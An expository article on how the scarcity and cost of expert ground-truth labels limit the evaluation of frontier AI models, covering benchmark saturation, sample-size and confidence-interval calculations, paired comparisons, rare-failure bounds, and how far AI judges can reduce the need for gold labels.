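# Ground-Truth Labels as the Binding Constraint on Evaluating Frontier and Superhuman AI Models

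## What ground truth is and why it runs short

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of answers or verdicts that people accept as correct when they measure a model's performance. Almost anyone can supply it for a program that sorts cat photographs from dog photographs. The language models of 2026 answer graduate-level science questions and draft legal documents. Far fewer people can say with authority whether those results are right, and for some tasks nobody can. A score is only as reliable as the verdicts used to compute it, so researchers have begun to ask whether the supply of verdicts now limits how well anyone can measure the strongest models.

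### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation is a collection of items, each a single question or task. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 academic questions, one of which asks how many paired tendons a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The answer is a number, whereas one of the 30 legal tasks in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) calls for what amounts to a short legal memo. The memo has to cover how the US Anti-Kickback Statute, which forbids paying for referrals in federal health programmes, defines "remuneration", and how that definition might apply to a client's patient assistance programme.

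A gold label is a verdict on an answer, and the evaluator accepts that verdict as correct. The label for the hummingbird question takes seconds to produce because the contributor who wrote the question also wrote down the number. Stored answers like this make up the answer key, which anyone can use to mark any model without the contributor's help. The memo has no such key. A lawyer may prepare a sample answer, but *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal writing, points out that no key can list every acceptable text. A lawyer therefore has to produce the gold label by reading the memo and either scoring it against a rubric (a written list of criteria with points) or comparing it with another memo.

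An AI judge is a model that grades another model's answers. Phan and colleagues use one for the clerical task of checking whether a final answer matches the key, accepting an equivalent decimal where the key has a fraction. Grading the memo is much harder because the AI judge has to make the legal assessment itself.

A model's score is the average of the verdicts on its answers. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) uses *s* for the gold label on an item, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *s̃* for the AI judge's verdict on the same answer. The evaluator wants the expected value of *s* over all possible items. Averaging *s* over the sampled items gives an estimate whose error shrinks as the number of items grows. Averaging *s̃* instead adds the judge's bias, which is the expected value of *s̃* − *s* and stays the same however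 many items the judge marks.

Expert labels are not always as reliable as the term "gold" suggests. Nagl reports a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same set of essays without an agreed scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers comparing pairs of documents agreed with the majority of their colleagues 66% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They generally read different versions of the documents, which accounts for some unknown part of the disagreement. Having more lawyers judge each memo would help, but a trustworthy verdict would then cost several times as much as a single lawyer's.

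### Who can supply the label

Some labels take little time to produce, even for items that good models get wrong. Staff at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual and asked which step first uses each part. Top models scored around 40%, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). A person with the manual can work out the answers in well under half an hour.

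The memo is an example of work that experts can label, but only at a high price. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from large firms at $1,000 an hour, and of lawyers recruited by a data company at $125. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI judges, puts the rate for oncologists at up to $500 an hour, for labelling tasks that can take several hours each. The hummingbird question was also expensive to label until a specialist wrote its answer key.

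There are also items that no human can label. An oracle is a source that gives the correct answer to any item in a domain. Once a model is superhuman, meaning better at a task than any person, no person can be the oracle for that task. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists four signs, any one of which is enough to show that evaluators have reached this point: people cannot verify a proposed reference answer, assess an answer as a whole, tell a hard question from an ambiguous one, or reliably write questions at the frontier. Marro and colleagues believe the shift is already under way, which is plausible in research mathematics. The furniture test suggests that it is less far along elsewhere.

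A question can have a ground-truth label even when no human can currently supply it. No expert knows the result of next month's election, but everyone will be able to look it up after the votes are counted. Epoch AI has collected mathematical problems that humans have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. People may also be able to label part of an answer when they can't label the whole. Marro and colleagues give the example of a 50-page proof, where a reader who could never certify all of it may still be able to judge whether one disputed step follows from the step before.

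### Labels that last and labels that do not

If an answer key costs *F* to produce and evaluators use it on *k* models, the cost per model is *F*/*k*, which falls as they test more models. If experts must instead read each model's work, at a cost of *g* per model, the cost per model never drops below *g*. Open-ended work like the memo normally has this recurring grading cost.

In Yang and colleagues' study, 51 lawyers spent 242 hours reviewing documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. At the rates above, that time was worth about $48,500, although lawyers donated much of it. A different model would write different documents, which someone would also have to read. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that each comparison took over an hour for professional work of many kinds.

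A rubric turns part of the recurring cost into a one-off cost. For *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of 872 open-ended legal items, three experts in turn worked on each item's reference answer and rubric. This cost about $154,000, or about $177 per item, and the rubrics can be reused for any number of models. The evaluator must still either pay a lawyer to apply them or use an AI judge and accept the risk of error.

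It is also unclear how much of a lawyer's judgement a rubric can capture. When lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study compared documents in pairs, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order of quality, compared with 0.15 for rankings from rubric scores. The better documents were also longer, and length seems to explain a good deal of the lawyers' preferences, so the advantage of comparison may be smaller. Other rubrics might also do better. Still, the pairwise labels tracked quality better in this experiment, and they are harder to reuse than rubric scores.

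### What stronger models change

An item that every model answers correctly adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't help the evaluator tell which model is better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top five models score so close together, near the highest score yet seen, that sampling error could account for the gaps. By its index, 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. Expert-curated benchmarks held up better than others of comparable age, though the comparison is rough because the groups still differ in age and older benchmarks tend to be more saturated. An answer key is therefore a recurring expense for evaluators, because it stops distinguishing the best models once its benchmark saturates.

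Replacing test items gets more expensive as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model this using the difficulty of an item, *θ*, and the capability of the best models, *c*. An item separates models best when *θ* is close to *c*, because the models all pass much easier items and all fail much harder ones. An item also loses value if it leaks into training data. As *c* rises, the evaluator has to keep buying new items of difficulty *c*, and Esposito and Zhang assume that their price rises at an increasing rate because fewer experts can write them.

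That assumption is less well supported than the mathematics around it. The evidence comes from micro1, a company that supplies expert labour for this kind of work and stands to gain from the belief that such labour is scarce. Professionals on its platform earn more per hour than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher in the hardest quarter of tasks than in the easiest. The difference shows that labour for harder tasks is more expensive, but it is little evidence that such labour can't be bought at any price.

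Mathematics is a better example of scarcity. According to Marro and colleagues, the standard tests went from grade-school arithmetic to research-level problems that take experts days to solve, all in about five years. Even experts who are willing to write questions often fail to make them hard enough. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made over 70,000 attempts to get about 13,000 questions that stumped the models of the day. As questions get harder to write, answers also get harder to grade. Many lawyers can spot an invented statute in a bad memo, but fewer can tell which of two good memos gives the client sounder advice.

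The worst problem arises when the model is more accurate than the labeller. Suppose a labeller, human or machine, answers 80 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A also gets 5 of the remaining 20 right and B gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. When they are marked against the labeller's answers, A gets no credit for the 5 questions that it got right and the labeller got wrong, but it does get credit for the 15 that both got wrong. A therefore scores 95 and B scores 85, which ranks the less accurate model higher.

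Dorner and colleagues prove that if questions have two possible answers and every model is right wherever the labeller is right, the labeller's verdicts rank the models in exactly the reverse order of their true accuracy. Real models' errors do not fit this pattern exactly, and the effect is weaker on questions with more than two possible answers. Dorner and colleagues note that the problem extends beyond AI judges to crowdworkers, people who label for pay without special expertise. Once a model is more accurate than the crowdworkers' majority vote, their labels are worth little compared with gold labels.

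### What it means for labels to be the binding constraint

Esposito and Zhang name "high-quality judgment" as the binding constraint on tests that can still distinguish between the best models, meaning the judgement of the few people at the very top of each field. Dorner and colleagues, who are not backed by a labour platform, also describe high-quality annotation as a growing bottleneck.

An input to an evaluation is binding if more of it would improve the evaluation and more of the other inputs would not. For example, an evaluator with a bigger computing budget can have a model write a thousand memos on the Anti-Kickback Statute, but without lawyers to read them, the evaluator will know no more than before about how good the model's memos are.

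An AI judge can grade model outputs, substituting computation for human labeling. How much ground-truth labels constrain evaluation depends heavily on how well the judge can replace them. Dorner and colleagues show that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, it can save at most half the ground-truth labels.

Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more items were less saturated, as one would expect if evaluators were limited by a shortage of labels. This is weaker support for the claim than it seems, because the result follows partly from how they built their index. The index divides the gap between the top models by a sampling error that shrinks as items are added to the test.

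Computing cost is also a serious candidate for the binding constraint on evaluation. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard of AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, cost about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks. An agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt, so a reliable score needs repeat runs, and eight runs would cost roughly $320,000. Most of these tasks come with automatic tests or stored answers, so hiring more experts to mark them would not lower the cost.

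The choice of tasks could also be the binding constraint. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by the hours a human expert would need. The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the newsletter Understanding AI noted that the confidence interval for its result ran from 5 hours to 66. METR needs longer tasks to narrow that range, because marking the same answers more carefully would help little.

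It is hard to say whether this is a shortage of tasks or really a shortage of labels. Each task in the suite needs a human completion time, which also takes expert time to measure, and METR had measured it for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Epoch AI treats the shortage as a problem of choosing tasks and proposes four ways forward. Two of them, visual tasks and longer tasks, can keep grading easy. A third sets problems beyond human ability whose solutions a program can check. Only the fourth, accepting work that is hard to grade, again needs experts to do the grading.

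## How many labels a given precision needs

An evaluator paying for gold labels must first decide how precise the score should be. Even if every label is correct, the score on a sample of items will differ by chance from the score that unlimited items would give. The typical size of that difference is the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts the textbook formulas for standard error to language models by treating a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool.

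### The error in a single score

Suppose a model would answer a share *p* of all possible items correctly. The verdict on a random item is 1 with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1 − *p*. Its variance, which is its average squared distance from *p*, is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², and this simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent verdicts divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

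SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Because *n* is under a square root, halving the error takes four times the labels.

With a large sample, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors (SE) is a 95% confidence interval. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times with new items, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true *p*. Setting 1.96 × SE equal to the desired margin *h* gives the number of labels needed, *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*h*².

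| Margin (95% interval) | Labels if *p* = 0.5 | Labels if *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 35 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 138 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 864 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 3,457 |

An accuracy of *p* = 0.5 requires the most labels, because *p*(1 − *p*) reaches its maximum of 0.25 there. A model that scores 90% needs only about a third as many for the same margin of error. But an evaluator who tests strong models will probably want a narrower margin, because a rise from 90% to 92% removes a fifth of the model's remaining errors.

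At LexRubric's expert rate of about $177 per item, measuring a score of 50% to within ±5 points would cost about $68,000, ±2 points about $425,000, and ±1 point about $1.7 million.

Benchmarks of research mathematics are far smaller than most of the sample sizes in the table. The First Proof challenge has ten problems, so a model that solves six scores 60%, with a margin of about ±30 points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* has 43 very hard problems, 41 of them private. A model that solved 36 of those 41 would score 88%, with a margin of about ±10 points. On all 338 FrontierMath problems, a score of 50% would have a margin of about ±5 points, and reducing it to ±2 would take seven times as many problems. These margins cover only chance variation in which problems are in the test. Wrong labels add further error, which using several graders per problem can reduce.

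### Comparing two models

Evaluators often want to know which of two models is better, and this takes more labels than measuring one model to a similar precision. If the evaluator tests each model on its own random sample of *n* items, the variances of the two scores add, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.5/*n*) when both scores are near 50%.

By convention, a gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5%. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall below that threshold by chance half the time. Detecting the gap 80% of the time, known as 80% power, requires a true gap of 2.80 standard errors, which is 0.84 above the threshold. For a true gap of 2 points, solving 0.02 = 2.80 × √(0.5/*n*) gives about 9,800 items per model, about four times the 2,401 items that give a single score a margin of ±2 points.

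Comparing two models takes fewer labels when both are tested on the same items. If each model gets a separate sample, one may happen to get harder items than the other. Sharing items prevents this, and the difference between the scores then depends only on the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

Let *d* be the share of items on which the two verdicts differ, and *δ* the true gap. The difference between the verdicts is +1 or −1 on those items and 0 on the rest, so its variance is *d* − *δ*². The evaluator needs *n* = 2.80² × (*d* − *δ*²)/*δ*² shared items.

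| Items on which the verdicts differ | Shared items to detect a 2-point gap | Shared items to detect a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 1,560 |
| 25% | 4,900 | 780 |
| 20% | 3,900 | 620 |
| 10% | 1,950 | 310 |

If two models each score about 50% and their errors are independent, only one of them will be right on about half the items, and pairing their results would not improve precision. If only one is right on 20% of the 3,900 items, the better model is right on about 430 of those and the other on about 350. The remaining 3,100 or so items, which both models get right or both get wrong, have no effect on the gap between their scores.

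Real models seem to disagree somewhat more often than in the 20% case. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. For models of similar strength that answer each item once, the variance of the difference was usually close to *p*(1 − *p*). Near a score of 50%, the verdicts therefore differ on about a quarter of the items, so detecting a 2-point gap would take about 4,900 shared items.

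Pairing can save even more labels on questions with short answers. If both models give the same answer, the gold label can't change the gap between their scores. The evaluator can run both models on a large set of unlabelled items and pay experts to label only those where the answers differ. For true-or-false questions with 20% disagreement, this takes about 780 labels instead of 3,900. The saving is smaller when there are many possible answers, because the models can both be wrong but give different answers. The method doesn't measure either model's accuracy, and it doesn't help with legal memos, because no two memos are the same.

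### Running the same items again

A model may get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. Averaging over several runs reduces this noise, but it does nothing about the luck of which items are in the test. If the model answers each of *n* items *K* times, the variance of its score is

(*V*_items + *V*_answers/*K*)/*n*

where *V*_items measures how much the model's chance of success varies from item to item, and *V*_answers how much its verdicts vary on a given item. More runs shrink only the second term, while more items shrink both.

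In an example from Miller, the model's chances of success on the items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes *V*_items 1/12 and *V*_answers 1/6. Compared with one run per item, two runs cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, which is the reduction from tripling the number of items.

Counting repeated answers as new items understates the standard error. If an evaluator runs the model in this example ten times on 100 items and enters *n* = 1,000 into the formula for a single score, the formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points, but the true figure is 3.2.

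Repeated runs on the same items can still be worthwhile when labels are scarce, because with an answer key they take only computing time. If experts have to grade the answers and can grade only a fixed number, the variance is lowest when each graded answer comes from a different item, so repeats make sense only if the items themselves are expensive to write.

Miller also gives an example in which two models answer the same 198 items. Running each item ten times instead of once lowers the smallest score gap the evaluator can detect with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5. On the same assumptions, unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6 points, while 1,980 different items run once each would lower it to 4.2.

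Repeated runs help more when a model's answers vary more from run to run, and Wang found that in paired comparisons this noise is typically larger than the noise from items. Pairing removes most of the noise from items, but the noise from answers remains until the evaluator averages over runs. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models that score about 50% must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant with separate samples and single runs. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

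An evaluator could also remove the noise from answers entirely by making the model always give its most probable answer. Miller advises against this, partly because it changes the behaviour under test. In a true-or-false version of the example with evenly spread chances, it also raises *V*_items from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance then equals that of a single ordinary run, and repeating the test can no longer reduce it.

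Sometimes only the particular items matter, as with a list of famous open problems. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguish accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions. Repeated runs are enough to measure accuracy on the fixed benchmark to any desired precision. Estimates of accuracy on all similar questions need wider uncertainty intervals, and NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions.

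Evaluators don't always distinguish variation between runs from variation between tasks. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for computing confidence intervals from run-to-run variation alone. Those intervals indicate how well a model would do on the same tasks again, but most readers want to know how well it would do on other tasks of the same kind.

### Items that come in groups

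The formula for the standard error assumes that the items are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption because writing several questions about one text takes less work than finding a new text for each. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong, so a second question about the same passage adds less information than a question about a new passage.

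The remedy is to group the verdicts by passage and include the correlations within each group in the variance. When Miller did this with results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 points to 1.34. The 9,622 labels therefore gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones.

If all groups have the same size *m*, and two verdicts from the same group have correlation *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for this grouping raised its standard error by a factor of 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 and means its 2,500 items give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, the standard error rose by only 10%. An evaluator who pays a specialist to write ten questions should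 expect to learn less if they are all about one paper than if they are about ten different papers.

### When the sample is small

The multiplier of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that the average of many independent results approaches. The normal distribution is a poor approximation when there are few items or the true score is near 0% or 100%, because the distribution of possible scores is then lumpy and lopsided. The evaluator also has to substitute the observed score for the unknown *p*. If a model gets ten items out of ten right, the formula gives a margin of ±0, even though ten items can't prove that the model is perfect.

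Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual confidence intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT) to justify a normal approximation. They drew true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, simulated tests of 3 to 100 items, and counted how often the intervals contained the truth. At 100 items, the 95% intervals missed it 7.5% of the time instead of the expected 5%, and the results were worse for smaller tests. The bootstrap, which estimates the error by resampling the observed verdicts, also did poorly. When every verdict is "correct", every resample is identical, so the bootstrap estimates an error of zero.

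The Wilson interval works better than the normal approximation. It computes the standard error separately for each possible value of *p* and keeps the values that could plausibly have produced the observed score. For a score of ten out of ten, it runs from 72% to 100%. For the 36 out of 41 in the FrontierMath example, it runs from 74% to 95%, compared with 78% to 98% for the normal approximation.

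Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval for a single model's score. For clustered items and paired comparisons, they found that only Bayesian methods stayed reliable in small samples. They give no exact cut-off for the normal approximation but accept it for benchmarks with thousands of items. They therefore do not substantially disagree with Miller, whose formulas assume many items.

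A better way of calculating the interval doesn't make a small sample more informative. If a model solves six problems out of ten, the Wilson interval still runs from 31% to 83%. Once models solve some of the problems in a set and fail others, comparing them takes as many items on a very hard test as on an easier one, even if they can't solve the hard problems by guessing. Wang accepts that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem.

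### Failures that never appear

Safety evaluators often look for rare failures and may find none. If a model fails on a share *f* of items, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent items is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit for *f* is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

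After 100 items without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 items without a failure, 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000, and 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. A single failure in *n* items raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. These figures assume that the grader notices every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the limit when no failures are observed doubles to 6/*n*.

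Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose a model's true failure rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, and it has no failures on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. This result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it barely helps to distinguish them. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts shift the odds tenfold towards the lower one. A benchmark of ordinary size can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces this problem to work by Littlewood and Strigini in 1993.

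Evaluators can also look for tests that give more evidence per trial instead of collecting more labels. Kaur imagines an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack would then be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure on a benchmark where the failure rate is either 1 in 1,000 or half that. The percentages are illustrative, and an evaluator would have to measure them for a real attack using models already known to be safe or unsafe.

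### How often evaluators report the error

Most published benchmarks have not reported enough for readers to judge how precise their results are. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review ends about when Miller's paper came out, so practice may have improved since.

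The omission can matter even for very large benchmarks. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not statistically significant. Each would have passed the usual test on its own, but Chandrahas applied a stricter threshold because nine models make 36 possible pairs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, one or two of those pairs would look different by chance even if all the models were equally good. A paired test might have found some of the three gaps significant, but it requires item-by-item results, which were not public.

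Reporting standards have begun to cover statistical uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological evaluations, requires at least a confidence interval or similar measure, and gives full credit only if the report also states the number of runs. A NIST draft on benchmark evaluations also recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov.

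## How far AI judges reduce the number of labels

An AI judge can mark thousands of answers for the price of a few expert labels, but the resulting score is biased. Debiasing uses a small set of expert labels to estimate that bias and subtract it. The number of labels needed depends mostly on how closely the judge's verdicts track the experts'.

### How debiasing works

Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and the judge accepts 70% of the answers. Experts then label 100 of the answers, picked at random, and accept 64. The judge accepted 72 of the same 100, so its average error is +8 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's 70% gives a debiased score of 62%.

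Another way to reach 62% is to start from the experts' 64% and subtract 2 points. The judge accepted 72% of the sample but only 70% of the whole set, which suggests that the sampled answers were slightly better than the rest. With an unreliable judge this adjustment mostly adds noise, so evaluators scale it down. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. With the best scaling, the variance of the debiased score is

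σ²[(1 − ρ²)/*n* + ρ²/*M*]

Here *n* is the number of gold labels, and *M* is the number of answers the judge marks, including the labelled ones. σ² is the variance of a single gold label, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the gold label, which is 1 if they always match and 0 if the verdict gives no information about the label. The judge's verdicts account for a share ρ² of the variation in the gold labels. Having the judge mark more answers reduces the sampling error from that share, but only more gold labels reduce the error from the rest.

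Without the judge, the variance would be σ²/*n*. Dividing this by the variance above gives the sample efficiency factor, 1/(1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*M*)), which approaches 1/(1 − ρ²) as *M* grows. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) derives a rule for planning studies from the same formula. If ρ² is 0.7 and the judge marks 2,000 answers, 65 gold labels give the same precision as 200 without the judge. At least 60 gold labels would be needed for that precision, however many answers the judge marked.

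When ρ² is low, extra verdicts from an AI judge do almost nothing to reduce the number of human labels needed. *The RAT* (2026), a paper on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, added up to 5,000 verdicts from GPT-4o mini to 200 human labels. The judge accepted so many wrong answers that its verdicts could not replace even a modest amount of human labelling. Adding more judges has a similar limit, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models judging how pairs of sentences relate were worth only about two independent votes.

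Evaluators can't work out a judge's bias from its verdicts alone. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that compare two answers and tend to favor the more elaborate one. Such a judge would give the same verdicts if elaborate answers were better by some amount and its bias toward them were weaker by the same amount, so more comparisons can't separate quality from bias. An evaluator needs either some trusted labels or a different test design, such as showing the judge the same content in plain and elaborate versions.

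### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates reduces the number of gold labels needed by at most half. Their proof assumes that the judge marks each answer as right or wrong and that experts label a random sample of answers. It also assumes that the evaluator wants an unbiased estimate based on the verdicts, without using the content of the questions. The judge must agree with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly.

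That last assumption compares skill at marking answers with skill at producing them. The comparison is exact on true-or-false questions, because the judge's agreement with the gold labels is the same as its own accuracy on the questions. For other tasks, it is fair only if marking an answer is about as hard as producing one.

Dorner and colleagues start their proof from the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates. They use it to show that no such estimate can have a lower variance than the formula above gives. Once the judge has marked enough answers, the reduction in labels therefore depends only on ρ², which they then show can't exceed one half.

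Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge also makes five mistakes. In the most helpful case, the judge rejects all five wrong answers, and its mistakes are rejections of five right ones. Only half of the ten rejected answers are then wrong, even though the judge is right 95% of the time. ρ² is 0.47, so the judge reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.9.

For the general case, let *b* be the model's true score and *r* the probability that an answer is right, given the judge's verdict on it. Before the verdict, the variance of the gold label is *b*(1 − *b*). After it, the variance that remains is the average of *r*(1 − *r*), and ρ² is the share that has gone. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, the remaining variance is at least (1 − *b*)/2, so

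ρ² ≤ 1 − [(1 − *b*)/2]/[*b*(1 − *b*)] = 1 − 1/(2*b*) ≤ 1/2

The factor is therefore at most 2*b*, which is close to 2 only for a model that is nearly always right. For a model that scores 70%, a judge of equal accuracy gives a factor of at most 1.4. The maximum is lower still on true-or-false questions if the model is right wherever the judge is right, because the judge then accepts all the model's wrong answers. Dorner and colleagues put the maximum in that case at 1.125.

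They also measured the factor on models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, they replaced the answer key with a judge's own answers and counted a model as right when it matched the judge. Even assuming unlimited verdicts, the factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot replies, the factor for GPT-4's verdicts on six models sometimes came close to 2 but never reached it.

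Dorner and colleagues also let the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no. This raised the factor on MMLU, but it remained below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are now obsolete, but the proof doesn't depend on which models the evaluator uses, so it also applies to a 2026 model judging its successor.

### What a mixed budget buys

Suppose an evaluator has $40,000, a gold label costs $100, and a judge verdict costs $0.10, including the computation to produce the answer. Spending everything on gold labels buys 400 of them, which measure a score near 50% to within ±4.9 points. If the judge has ρ² = 0.5, the evaluator can do better by buying both. With *c*_judge and *c*_gold as the two prices, the variance is lowest when

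*n*/*M* = √[((1 − ρ²)/ρ²) × (*c*_judge/*c*_gold)]

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent rule. Here the ratio of gold labels to verdicts is √0.001, or about one gold label for every 32 verdicts. The best plan is therefore to buy about 388 gold labels and 12,000 verdicts, which shrinks the margin to ±3.6 points. Getting that margin from gold labels alone would take about 750 of them and cost $75,000. Of the $40,000 budget, $38,800 still goes to the experts.

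The plan also needs 12,000 prompts. Using fewer increases the ρ²/*M* term in the variance, and spending the spare money on experts doesn't offset that increase.

| Prompts available | Gold labels bought | 95% margin | Gold labels needed without the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | ±4.9 points | 400 |
| 500 | 399 | ±4.7 points | 440 |
| 1,320 | 398 | ±4.0 points | 610 |
| 3,000 | 397 | ±3.7 points | 700 |
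| 12,000 | 388 | ±3.6 points | 750 |

When prompts are limited, a judge helps more if experts label a smaller share of them. With 1,320 prompts and 220 gold labels, a judge reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 2 for unlimited prompts. Experts can grade a model's answers to all ten First Proof problems, in which case a judge adds nothing.

Writing the prompts may cost more than labelling the answers. At LexRubric's $177 per item, 12,000 legal items would cost about $2.1 million. Debiasing works best where prompts are plentiful and labels are expensive, as with logs of real users' questions.

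The example also assumes a judge that agrees with experts about 85% of the time, which is what ρ² = 0.5 typically requires when the model scores 50%. Such a judge must be much better at marking answers than the model is at producing them. A judge that agreed with experts only 50% of the time would not reduce the number of labels needed.

### Why agreement misleads

Evaluators usually defend an AI judge by reporting how often it agrees with experts. If half the answers are right, and the judge is equally likely to err on right and wrong ones, an agreement rate *a* corresponds to a correlation of ρ = 2*a* − 1 between the judge's labels and the experts' labels. The judge can then reduce the number of gold labels needed by at most a fraction ρ².

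| Agreement with experts | ρ² | Gold labels saved, at most | Sample efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.10 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 25% | 1.3 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 49% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 64% | 2.8 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 81% | 5.3 |

GDPval's automated grader agrees with human experts about 66% of the time, which would save about a tenth of the labels on these assumptions.

When most of a model's answers are right, a judge's high agreement with the true labels is even weaker evidence that it can save labels. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its answers at random. The judge's verdicts match the true labels 82% of the time and have no average bias, but they carry no information about which answers are right, so they save no labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can have any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100% and still save no labels.

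Agreement also does little to limit the bias in raw verdicts. A judge with 85% agreement could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so the ranking would be certain only if the models were more than 30 points apart. Yet a judge with low agreement can rank models well if its errors don't depend on which model it is judging. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time on MMLU and otherwise chose a wrong answer at random, and it preserved the ranking almost perfectly.

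A more useful check measures the judge separately on right and wrong answers. Youden's index, *J*, is the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. It is 0 for a judge that accepts answers at random and 1 for a perfect judge. Dorner and colleagues show that *ρ*², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, is at least 4*b*(1 − *b*)*J*², where *b* is the model's accuracy. A high *J* therefore guarantees some saving in labels unless the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

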